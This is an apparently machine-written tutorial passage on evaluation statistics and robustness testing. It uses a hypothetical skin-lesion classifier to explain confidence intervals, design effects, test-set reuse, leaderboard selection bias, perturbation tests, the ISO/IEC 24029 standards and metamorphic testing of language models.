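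| Metric | Count | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1,800 of 2,000 | 90% | 88.6% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 1,710 of 1,900 | 90% | 88.6% to 91.3% |
| Sensitivity | 90 of 100 | 90% | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| Precision | 90 of 280 | 32.1% | 26.9% to 37.8% |
| Sensitivity on dark skin, if the classifier caught five of ten | 5 of 10 | 50% | 23.7% to 76.3% |

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes how often the method produces an interval that contains the true value. If many teams each tested a classifier on their own random sample, about 95% of their intervals would contain it.

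Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models to see how often different intervals contain the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the simplest 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that treats all accuracies as equally likely before the test. They accept that the simplest interval works with thousands of cases, but argue that nobody can say in advance how many are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use. The lesion data support this recommendation. For accuracy, the simplest interval and the Wilson interval agree to within 0.1 points, but for sensitivity the simplest interval is 84.1% to 95.9%, about 1.5 points too high at both ends.

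The amount of test data needed depends on the rare class. Another 10,000 benign lesions would not narrow the interval for sensitivity. To estimate sensitivity as precisely as accuracy, the makers would need 2,000 melanomas, which means 40,000 lesions at a prevalence of 5% and 400,000 at 0.5%. Adding extra melanomas to the test set costs much less than collecting that many lesions.

This uncertainty also affects the decision whether to use the classifier. With ten missed melanomas, it was better than referring everyone as long as a missed melanoma was no worse than 171 false alarms. That limit falls to about 98 if the classifier's true sensitivity is 82.6% and rises to about 310 if it is 94.5%. Someone who considers a missed melanoma as bad as 50 false alarms can still conclude that the classifier is better, but someone who considers it as bad as 150 needs a larger test to decide.

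ISO/IEC TS 4213, as published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, requires performance claims to take account of the number and distribution of test cases. It recommends, but does not require, reporting significance tests or stating that none were done. A confidence interval covers only sampling error, not problems such as wrong labels or an unfamiliar camera.

### Several images of the same patient

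These formulas assume that every case adds new information. Suppose the 2,000 images came instead from 400 patients with five each. A patient's photographs share the same skin and often the same lighting, so a classifier that is wrong about one is more likely to be wrong about the others. The design effect, a formula from survey statistics, measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

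Here m is the number of images per patient, and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's results, right or wrong, on two images of the same patient. With five images per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 2,000 images give about as much information as 667 independent ones. The interval for accuracy widens to 87.5% to 92.1%. More photographs of the same patients would narrow it only slightly, because at this correlation even an unlimited number per patient gives no more information than two independent images. This loss of precision occurs even without leakage, when none of the patients appears in the training data.

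In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested the formula on school mathematics problems generated from templates. A small language model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. The usual 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

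The design effect predicted a 2.8-fold increase in the standard deviation, but the increase was 3.5-fold on the problems set aside for checking. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, whereas the tests with 100 templates used up much of a small pool, which made their scores unusually stable. When Qiu allowed for the size of the pool, the prediction matched the observed increase.

The correlation is hard to estimate from a test with few groups. The common remedy of resampling whole templates from the test raised coverage only to 85% with ten templates. Widening the intervals with a correlation estimated from other questions raised coverage to 93–98% on the tests with repeated templates. Similarly, the makers of a lesion classifier with few test patients could use the correlation from an earlier test with many patients.

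### Choosing the model with the best score

Suppose the makers test 20 models on the same 2,000 lesions, and each model has a true accuracy of 90%, with errors independent of the others'. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation here is 0.67 percentage points, so the top-scoring model will appear about 1.25 points better than it is (1.87 × 0.67). A confidence interval offers little protection, because in about 40% of such comparisons the top scorer's 95% interval would lie entirely above its true accuracy.

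The effect is again largest for the rare class. If the makers chose a model by sensitivity instead, it would typically miss only about five of the 100 test melanomas, although it would miss ten of every 100 melanomas in use.

The bias grows slowly with the number of models, reaching about 2.2 points of accuracy for the best of 1,000. It is smaller if the models tend to make the same mistakes, because their scores then rise and fall together. A correlation of 0.75 between the scores would halve it. It is also smaller if one model really is more accurate than the rest, because chance then has less effect on which model scores highest.

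When developers compare a fixed list of models, they can widen the intervals to allow for the selection. The Bonferroni correction, which TS 4213 lists, divides the permitted error rate by the number of models. With 20 models, each gets a 99.75% interval, which extends about 2 percentage points on each side of an accuracy of 90%. The correction works only if the developers count every model they tried, including the failures.

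In practice, developers often look at a score, change the model and test again, so each result influences the next model. This adaptive reuse can inflate the score much more than choosing the best model from a fixed list. For example, someone could get a perfect score without looking at any of the photographs. They would start by answering "benign" for all 2,000 lesions, then change one answer at a time to "melanoma". Accuracy would rise by 0.05 percentage points if the change was right and fall by the same amount if it was wrong, so after about 2,000 submissions they would know every correct answer.

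### Keeping a test set usable

The safest remedy is a final test set that developers use only once, after making all their choices. If the system fails and they revise it, they need new cases for the next final test. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, applies the same idea by splitting each test set in two. Competitors see their scores on the public portion during the contest, but scores on the private portion determine the winner. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal questions, has a released part, a hidden part and a reserve of 672 questions that will replace the hidden part if it leaks.

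Splitting a small test set makes the resulting estimates less precise. Keeping half of the lesion classifier's test melanomas for a final test would widen the interval for a sensitivity of 90% to 78.6–95.7%.

Organisers can also limit how many times developers query the test set, or how much each answer reveals. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) proposes a leaderboard that announces a new score only when a submission beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin. Someone guessing one label at a time would learn nothing, because a gain of 0.05 points is too small to report. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness in this method that allows severe overfitting to the leaderboard when the sample is small.

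In the reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, a program compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout (the test data). If the two roughly agree, the program returns the training score, so the developer learns almost nothing new about the holdout. If they differ, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. The noise has to be large enough to hide individual cases, so the method suits large test sets much better than one with 100 melanomas.

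### How much harm reuse has done

By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade improving image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two public collections of labelled pictures, and had commonly tuned their models on the test images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The models' accuracy was lower on the new test sets than on the originals, by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet.

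The drop could have come from overfitting to the old images, from differences between the old and new images, or from sampling error. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error could explain only about one percentage point of the drop. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones. If overfitting were the main cause, they should have lost more, because they came after more years of tuning on the old images. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test set, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

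Recht and colleagues asked paid workers to pick out the pictures that showed a given object, then built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool. On the set that best matched how often workers had selected the original images, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set, probably just because the new images were harder. On the set of images workers selected most often, it was 2.1 points higher. The team had checked the labels in both sets, so a seemingly minor choice about which correctly labelled pictures to include changed accuracy by about 14 points.

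The smaller losses of the better models are weaker evidence against overfitting than they seem, because a model near 100% has few points to lose. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, which nearly tripled its error rate. The weakest fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, which almost doubled its error rate. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier a skill. It predicts roughly these results if the new images were harder by the same amount for all classifiers. This makes it unlikely that overfitting grew much over the years, but the experiment cannot rule out overfitting that affected every classifier equally.

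Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner test, because the public and private cases usually come from a random split and so should be equally hard. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions. In the 34 that used accuracy, most average differences were within two percentage points, and they favored the public score about as often as the private one. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest competitions, the difference was at most about one percentage point, even though one of these competitions had received 35,000 submissions.

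Five of the 34 competitions had larger differences. One had not split its data randomly, and the others had small test sets. In one of these, about 4,000 cases came from only seven people. Cases from the same person are correlated, so they can provide much less information than the same number of independent cases. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against adaptive overfitting. The lesion classifier's test set has 2,000, so its makers can take only limited reassurance from the Kaggle results.

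Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why reuse did little harm, but find little evidence to favor either. Researchers may have behaved roughly as the Ladder prescribes, building only on clear improvements. Or the models may have been too similar for selection to exploit chance differences, and the networks did share many of their errors on CIFAR-10. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) similarly reports that public and private scores on Kaggle generally move together, though with considerable variation.

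Public leaderboards for language models give more cause for concern. On Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the votes determine each model's rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-rated one would appear about two standard errors better than it was. The Arena had no equivalent of Kaggle's private scores, which would correct such an advantage.

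Companies that took part more also received more user questions, which they could use for training. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, but the count of private versions does not depend on their views. They recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

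The reassuring results from 2019 also came from models that had not trained on the test questions. Some of the language models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) did train on them, which is leakage, a separate problem from reusing a test set.

### Language models that answer differently each time

The lesion classifier always gives the same answer for the same photograph, so repeating its test would produce exactly 90% again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a small early difference can change the result.

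Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between identical runs of agents, language models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps. They ran three models with two sets of tools and two randomness settings, ten times each, on the 500 programming problems of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Turning off the random choice of words did not remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers group requests still differ between runs. An improvement of two or three points in a single run may therefore be noise.

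An average success rate can also hide how unreliable an agent is. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems per attempt on average, but over five attempts it solved 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% all five times. The last figure matters most to a user who needs the system to work every time.

Scores vary more between runs on some tests than on others. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports three runs of each benchmark, and almost 90% of the results vary by less than one point. The most variable benchmark has only 100 questions. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up software, scores have standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points over three runs, but the ranking barely changes.

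Repeated runs measure only part of the uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. With N questions and K runs of each,

standard error = √((data variance + prediction variance / K) / N)

Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving each of 500 problems. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error of its score from 2.2 percentage points to 0.7. Another agent always solves the same 250 problems and always fails the rest. Its ten runs all give 50%, but its standard error is still 2.2 points, because a different 500 problems could have been easier or harder. Wang criticises evaluations that report only the variation between runs, since perfect agreement between runs does not show how an agent would score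 on new questions. Repeated runs help more when two models answer the same questions, because much of the error from the choice of questions then cancels out.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) provides guidance on these problems, written for NIST. The agency's announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the particular questions in a test) from generalised accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Validation nearly always concerns generalised accuracy. The usual standard error gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without there being good evidence that they would differ on new questions.

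Keller and colleagues also recommend considering generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. In data from 22 language models, the method often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, and the difficulty estimates can help find faulty questions. However, the method needs more assumptions. Evaluators can test some of them against the data, but this takes statistical expertise, whereas an inspector can check a Wilson interval with a pocket calculator.

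## How perturbation tests are designed

To measure a lesion classifier's accuracy on blurred photographs, its makers could blur its 2,000 test photographs and run it again. Testing it on another 100,000 sharp photographs would narrow its confidence intervals but wouldn't measure its accuracy on blurred ones.

As Tamponi and colleagues argue, a robustness test has to specify what must stay stable and under which changes. For the lesion classifier, both sensitivity and specificity have to stay stable. If the test covered only sensitivity, a classifier that flagged every unclear photograph would pass. The developers then have to list the changes, turn each one into a procedure that software can apply, and check that the labels are still correct afterwards.

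### Listing the changes

According to Tamponi and colleagues, which changes matter depends on the use case, the data and the type of model. A system that reads CT scans may have to handle differences in scanner, patient size and radiation dose. Images can be noisy or blurred, and text can vary in its characters, words or whole sentences.

The ISO/IEC draft 24029-3 describes two ways to compile the list of perturbations. Working top-down, developers break the conditions of use into parts, such as weather, lighting and road conditions for a self-driving car. Working bottom-up, they collect failures from real use and look for the causes. Developers of a skin-lesion classifier could think of dim light without collecting any data, but they might need a pilot study to learn that people photograph moles through a wet phone case.

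A first list for the phone app might look like this:

| Change in use | Transformation | Severity scale | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera out of focus | Gaussian blur | Width of the blur on the skin, in millimetres | Same, until the blur hides the lesion's features |
| Dim light | Darken the image and add noise | Share of the original light that remains | Same, while the lesion is visible |
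| Hair over the mole | Draw hairs on the image | Share of the lesion covered | Same, while most of the lesion is visible |
| Phone held at an angle | Rotate the image | Degrees | Same at every angle |
| Unfamiliar phone | None; take new photographs | Number of phone models tested | Same |

The last row has no transformation because phones differ in colour, sharpening and compression at once, and software can only roughly imitate the combination. Photographing the same lesions with several phones costs more, but it tests the real change.

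### Severity scales

A transformation needs a definition exact enough for another team to reproduce it. Gaussian blur, for example, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and nearby pixels, with weights that follow a bell curve of standard deviation σ. Developers often give σ in pixels, which is ambiguous if the system shrinks its inputs. If they blur a phone photograph 3,000 pixels wide with a σ of 3 pixels and the system then reduces it to 224 pixels, σ shrinks to about 0.2 pixels and the blur has almost no effect. Developers should state whether they apply the blur before or after resizing or, better, for skin photographs, give σ in millimetres of skin.

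This also lets them calculate what the blur removes. For a detail that repeats every λ millimetres,

remaining contrast = exp(−2π²σ² / λ²)

Melanomas often have irregular borders. If a border has a notch every millimetre, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.1 mm leaves 82% of the notches' contrast, while 0.3 mm leaves 17% and 0.6 mm leaves less than 0.1%. The damage grows much faster than σ, so severity levels with evenly spaced values of σ would not increase the damage in equal steps.

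Perturbation levels should reflect what users will send. If the test's designers measure the blur in photographs from a pilot study, they can set one level at the typical value and another at the value that only one photograph in 100 exceeds. A scale from 1 to 5 that is not based on such measurements can rank systems, but it doesn't show how often level 4 occurs in use.

### Blur that hides the border

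A perturbation test reuses the original labels, so it assumes that the change doesn't alter the correct answer. This assumption is safe for a slight rotation but much harder to defend for a blur of 0.6 mm, which erases the notches in a melanoma's border.

In one sense the label is still correct, because the patient has melanoma however bad the photograph is. But if the border was the only visible sign and the photograph no longer shows it, no classifier or doctor could reliably detect the melanoma from that image. Counting a miss as a classifier failure would then penalize the model for poor image quality.

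The makers can look for the limit by showing altered photographs to dermatologists who have not seen the originals. They should ask the dermatologists whether each photograph is good enough to judge, rather than whether to refer the patient, because cautious doctors might refer every unclear case and the blur would then seem to improve their sensitivity. Suppose the dermatologists can judge 196 of 200 randomly chosen photographs without blur, 190 at 0.3 mm and 84 at 0.6 mm. The original labels are then a fair standard at 0.3 mm but not at 0.6 mm.

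*SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering image models, leaves out the highest of five severity levels in a popular set of altered images because the damage often hides the object. This makes sense for research on models, but the app's users will still send badly blurred photographs, so its makers need to know how the app performs on them.

They could therefore keep the level and change the expected answer to "take another photograph". The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 allows this approach, since it says a system can achieve robustness by detecting a problem and handing over to a person. The test then needs to measure both the share of unusable photographs that the app rejects and the share of usable ones that it rejects, because an app that rejected everything would get a perfect score on the first measure alone.

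A third option, removing each photograph when it becomes unreadable, is the worst of the three. Melanomas with faint borders would probably be removed first, so the test would get easier as the blur got stronger. The results at different severities would also no longer come from the same patients. Removing photographs because the classifier got them wrong would be even worse.

### Running the test

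The makers should apply every change to the same test cases, so that each altered photograph differs from its original only in the tested condition. ISO/IEC call such a pair a minimal pair. Comparing sharp photographs from one clinic with blurred ones from another would mix the effect of blur with differences between the patients. Two separate data sets may be the only choice for changes that software can't imitate, such as a new population, but the conclusion is then weaker.

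Even a minimal pair can contain an unintended difference. Hendrycks and Dietterich, whose set of altered images is the model for most later ones, saved their images as JPEGs, so an image with added noise also has slight compression damage. The lesion classifier's makers can avoid this by passing the unaltered photographs through the same software with the severity set to zero.

Many transformations have a random element, such as where a program draws hairs on an image. Software generates this randomness from a starting number called the seed, so reusing the seed reproduces the same hairs. The makers should fix several seeds before the test, report how much the results vary between them and keep the altered images. Reporting only the best result from 20 seeds would exaggerate performance, just as picking the best of 20 models would.

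Altered copies do not add patients, so the estimate of sensitivity still rests on 100 melanomas.

The final record should list which perturbations, severities and combinations the developers tested, and which they left out. ISO/IEC would require developers to test each perturbation separately where possible, and also to test "meaningful combinations". They have to be selective because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Four perturbations at five severities give 20 separate tests, but 1,295 if every combination is included. For eight perturbations, the numbers are 40 and almost 1.7 million. The useful combinations are those with a common cause. In dim light, for example, a phone keeps its shutter open longer, so noise and motion blur tend to occur together. A classifier that handles each of them alone may still fail when an image has both.

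### Sampled changes, searched changes and proofs

Suppose test designers rotate each photograph to 36 angles, and the classifier gets each photograph wrong at exactly one angle, which varies between photographs. Its average accuracy over the rotations is 97.2%, but its worst-case accuracy, the share of photographs it gets right at every angle, is zero.

Testers who sample perturbations at random estimate the average case, as an error rate with a confidence interval. If a program draws 1,000 random arrangements of hair on a photograph and none causes an error, the true error rate for that photograph is probably below 0.3%. This rate applies only to hair drawn by the program, so it is useful to the extent that the drawn hair resembles real hair.

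Some perturbation tests search for the worst case. Software tries changes to an input within a stated limit, keeps those that bring the system closer to an error, and builds on them. Finding one error proves that a failure exists, but not that it will ever happen by accident. If the search finds nothing, either there is no failure within that limit or the search was too weak to find it.

Formal methods try to prove that a network meets a requirement. According to ISO/IEC (2023), an analyst describes the network mathematically, states the requirement, and runs a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. One example it gives is that a network which recognises a car in a photograph must still do so after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. This property is local because the guarantee covers only that photograph. Global properties cover all possible inputs and are feasible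 mainly where each input variable has a meaning. For example, engineers can specify valid input ranges for a system that prevents aircraft collisions, but not for the pixels of a skin photograph.

For a given set of permitted changes, the methods bracket the worst case:

share of cases proved correct ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy after a search

If the makers could prove that the classifier stays correct for 70% of the photographs, and a search found errors on 18%, the worst-case accuracy would be between 70% and 82%. More computing time or better methods could raise the lower bound and reduce the upper one.

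Whether average or worst-case accuracy matters more depends on who causes the change. A patient whose shaky hands blur a photograph is not trying to fool the classifier, so average accuracy over realistic blur is informative. Someone who wants to deceive an insurer has a reason to search for a photograph that the classifier gets wrong, which makes worst-case accuracy more relevant.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

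The three parts of ISO/IEC 24029 cover neural networks only. Part 1, a technical report by ISO/IEC (2021), gives background without setting requirements. Its workflow has six steps: state the robustness goals, plan the tests, conduct them, analyse the outcomes, interpret the results, and decide whether the system has met the goals. Planning produces a testing protocol that records the reasons for the tests, their design and the intended analysis. ISO/IEC refer readers to the standard for clinical investigations of medical devices for details of what the protocol should include.

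If the system misses its goals, the team returns to an earlier step and may add goals or change metrics. Although this is a sensible way to improve a product, it is risky for validation and less strict than the AI Act, which requires metrics and thresholds to be defined beforehand. A provider that follows this workflow should at least keep the first protocol and the failed result.

Part 1 is also weak on what counts as a clear goal. ISO/IEC rightly reject the goal that a network should be robust to inputs unlike its training data, because a network could meet it or fail it completely depending on the inputs. But their improved version adds only that the inputs come from the same domain and may be real or hypothetical, and that certain metrics are available. It still doesn't specify a change, a severity or a threshold. A testable goal would be "Sensitivity falls by at most three percentage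 points under blur of up to 0.3 mm".

ISO/IEC include empirical methods, such as field trials, as well as statistical tests and formal proofs. Empirical methods rely on observation and expert judgement, so other teams can't always reproduce the results. Each type gives only a partial indication of robustness, and in practice evaluators combine them.

Part 2, published in 2023, covers formal methods. Developers must first define the domain, the set of inputs that the system should handle, by clear attributes. For a system that captures faces, these might include a minimum size of 40 by 40 pixels and more than 70% of the face visible. Part 2 then describes four properties:

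- stability, whether the output stays the same when the input varies over a domain
- sensitivity, how much the output varies (unrelated to the share of melanomas a classifier catches)
- relevance, how much each part of the input influences the output
- reachability, whether a system that acts in an environment can get into a given set of states, such as a collision

A stability criterion has to hold for every input in the domain, not just for a set of examples. It also depends on knowing the right answer in advance, as ISO/IEC (2022) explain in the draft of Part 2. Proving stability therefore requires the same check on the labels as an ordinary test.

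A proof attempt using abstract interpretation, one of the methods in Part 2, can end without a conclusion. The method passes ranges of pixel values through the network, rather than exact values, and calculates a range that covers all possible outputs. If every output in that range means "flag", no permitted change can alter the decision. But the calculated range is often too wide. For example, if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, x − x is always zero, but a method that treats the two terms separately allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess can build up over many layers until the range includes both decisions, even if the network never changes its answer. ISO/IEC warn that formal methods can be hard to apply to large networks.

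Part 3, which covers statistical methods, is still a draft. The Greek standards body has posted the December 2025 text, and voting on it has closed, according to ISO/IEC. The draft offers two main kinds of test. One compares the drop in performance with a tolerance set beforehand, which requires labels. In the other, developers define what the system should do in each case and measure how often it does something else, which often doesn't require labels.

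The draft also separates conditions inside the intended domain from those outside it. For a system designed to recognise the German spoken in Germany, a bad microphone is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside it. Testing on Austrian speakers doesn't imply that the system is suitable for them, but users can learn from the result what to expect. Developers should repeat some tests after moving a network to new hardware, because a phone may calculate with less numerical precision than the computer used for the original tests. They must also collect data during use and check them against the same thresholds.

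The draft handles sampling error less well than Part 1, in which ISO/IEC call for an appropriate statistical test before anyone decides that a system is robust. The draft compares the drop in performance with a threshold but states no allowance for chance, so with only 100 melanomas the lesion classifier could pass or fail by luck.

The European draft on computer vision, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18281* (2026), adds little on perturbations. Its Annex A, "Regularity Measures for Image Transformations", more likely concerns image registration than the alteration of test images. In registration, which the draft also covers, software warps one image to line up with another. *On Finite Difference Jacobian Computation in Deformable Image Registration* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers in that field measure a warp's irregularity by counting the points where it folds the image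 over itself. The measure could still help testers who stretch photographs of skin, since real skin does not fold through itself. But the annex is informative, so nobody has to apply it, and CEN-CENELEC leave robustness itself to another standard.

### ImageNet-C and later image tests

Most image suites follow the design that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced with ImageNet-C. They applied 15 types of damage to the images of ImageNet, the public picture collection. The types fall into four families:

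- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 perturbation types has five severity levels, which makes 75 conditions. Where possible, the perturbation also varies between images at the same severity. For example, each image gets a different fog pattern.

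To combine the results, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates over the five severities of each type and divide by the total for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

corruption error = sum of the network's five error rates / sum of AlexNet's five error rates

Dividing a network's errors by AlexNet's for each type of corruption keeps hard types such as fog from dominating easy ones. For ResNet-50, a newer network, the average of these ratios over all 15 types was 76.7%, but the figure was 57% for brightness and 89% for frosted-glass blur. The average also gives every type equal weight. A dermatology app will process many JPEG files and very few images with snow, so its makers should use the same method with their own list of corruptions.

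Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how networks handle damage they have not seen before, so they discouraged training on the 15 types of damage and asked researchers who did so to disclose it. Earlier work had found that training on one kind of blur did not prepare networks for other kinds. Product makers who expect blurred photographs, however, should train on them. A good result then shows that the classifier handles that blur, but it is poor evidence about changes nobody anticipated. The makers can get some evidence about such changes by leaving one type of damage out of training and testing on it.

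*LAION-C* (2025) points out that recent models trained on huge collections of web images have already seen the types of damage in ImageNet-C, and probably every realistic type. It therefore introduces six artificial types, with the objects sorted into 16 broad classes. The best models now match or outperform the best human observers on these images, whereas people used to be clearly better. Because no camera produces this damage, a model's score on it is only indirect evidence of how well the model handles photographs.

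The old perturbation types can still reduce accuracy. *SwordBench* reports that Gaussian noise visibly reduces the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used model trained on captioned images, from severity 3, and shot noise does so from severity 4. Only these two types reduced accuracy consistently across the networks tested, a difference that a single average over all 15 types would hide.

### Perturbation tests of language models

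For text, testers can swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors and measure severity by the share of words altered. Paraphrases have no natural severity scale, and testers often need another language model to write them. Testers can also vary the prompt's format, including capital letters, line breaks and the punctuation between a question and its answer options. These formatting choices rarely matter to a human reader.

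For *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues altered patients' messages with typing errors, extra spaces or more uncertain wording while leaving the clinical facts in place. These changes made language models about 7 to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage their condition at home. Extra spaces clearly should not affect medical advice, but uncertain wording is a weaker test of robustness, because a doctor might reasonably learn something from a patient's hesitation.

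The largest effects of prompt format come from older models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats for Llama 2 13B, a small model by current standards. This figure compares the best format with the worst, so a typical change of format has a smaller effect. If a product always inserts the user's text into the same template, its makers need to test that template thoroughly, and other templates matter less.

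Many language tasks have no single correct output to compare with, which software engineers call the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking whether two outputs have the expected relationship. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes how testers create a related input x′ from an input x and state a metamorphic relation that the inputs and the outputs f(x) and f(x′) should jointly satisfy. For example, replacing a word with a synonym should not change whether a system classifies a review as positive.

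The relation can also predict a change in the output. One test in the ISO/IEC draft adds a positive phrase to a text and checks that the system's confidence in a positive verdict does not fall by more than a set amount. If a language model wrote the lesion system's letters to doctors, the makers could change "left arm" to "right arm" in the findings and check that only that detail changes in the letter. Changing "no sign of melanoma" to "sign of melanoma" should reverse the recommendation.

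Because these tests need no human labels, testers can run them in great numbers. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collects 191 relations from earlier research and applies 36 of them to three language models on four tasks, using 561,297 groups of related inputs. In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) present the tool for running these tests and try it on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. Developers can add their own relations, tasks and models to it.

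The large study found false alarms to be a major problem. If a paraphrase changes the meaning, the test counts a correct change of answer as an error. Suppose a model gives conflicting answers for 80 of 1,000 pairs, and 40 of the paraphrases had changed the right answer. If the model answered all 40 of those correctly, it failed on only 40 of the 960 valid pairs, so its true failure rate is 4.2% instead of 8%. An otherwise identical model that wrongly kept its answer for those 40 pairs would get a better score. Faulty relations can therefore favour the worse model, and adding test cases will not correct this.

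People can check whether the meaning has survived in a sample of the altered texts, but not in half a million. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) studies an automatic version of this check and a method that uses explanations of the model's decisions to choose what to alter. An automatic checker may make the same mistakes as the tested model, so its makers should compare its results with human judgments before relying on it.

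Passing a perturbation test doesn't show that a model's answers are correct. If the expected relation between two answers is valid and the answers violate it, at least one must be wrong, though the test doesn't show which. If they satisfy it, both may still be wrong. A one-line program that labels every melanoma benign, for example, would often give two matching wrong answers, and would fail only when the answer was supposed to change.

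### Models that change too little

Most perturbation tests check whether a model reacts to changes it should ignore. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied the opposite failure, in which a small change to the input alters the correct answer but the model's prediction stays the same. They created such changes for image classifiers and had people judge what the altered images showed.

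Some of the classifiers came with a mathematical proof that no image change below a certain size would alter their output. Tramèr and colleagues stayed below that size and still changed the class that people saw in the image. The proofs were valid, but they guaranteed an error, because the classifiers had to give the original and altered images the same answer. Similarly, if photographs of a benign mole and a melanoma differed by less than the proven size, the classifier would have to be wrong about one of them.

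Defences against the usual attacks made excessive invariance worse. Tramèr and colleagues attribute it partly to the data, because standard datasets contain features that predict the label and withstand large changes, so a model can do well without using subtler ones. A lesion classifier might learn to rely on overall size and colour, which survive almost any blur, and make little use of the border. It would appear very robust in a blur test but miss small melanomas with irregular edges.

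The 2022 draft of ISO/IEC's Part 2 describes the balance between stability and sensitivity well. Stability means not responding to a change that is noise, and sensitivity means responding to one that is informative. A note in the published version gets sensitivity backwards, describing a more sensitive network as "less likely" to change its outputs when input changes are informative. This contradicts the definition directly above it.

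A test plan therefore needs some pairs in which the answer should change. For the lesion classifier, the best pairs may be photographs of the same mole before and after it became malignant. The skin, the position and perhaps the camera stay the same, while the correct answer changes from "benign" to "melanoma". Such pairs are rare, and the date of the change is often uncertain, so the makers might add photographs in which they have edited the mole's border and a dermatologist has confirmed that it now looks suspicious.

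## How the gap between clean and perturbed accuracy is calculated and read

Suppose the makers of the lesion classifier apply a Gaussian blur of 0.3 mm to all 2,000 test photographs. The classifier now detects 70 of the 100 melanomas instead of 90, and correctly identifies 1,690 of the 1,900 benign lesions instead of 1,710. It classifies 1,760 of the 2,000 photographs correctly, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 88%.

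### Absolute and relative gaps

There are several ways to express this loss as a single number:

absolute gap = clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy = 90% − 88% = 2 percentage points

relative gap = absolute gap / clean accuracy = 2 / 90 = 2.2%

retained share = perturbed accuracy / clean accuracy = 88 / 90 = 97.8%

The relative gap and the retained share add up to 100%, so a report needs only one of them. The sign of the gap can vary. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022), for example, subtracts clean accuracy from perturbed accuracy before dividing, so a loss is negative. A "2% drop" from 90% could mean a fall to 88% or to 88.2%, so reports should state the formula and write "percentage points" for the absolute gap.

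The same result looks much worse when expressed as a count of errors. The classifier makes 200 errors on the original photographs and 240 on the blurred ones, an increase of 20%.

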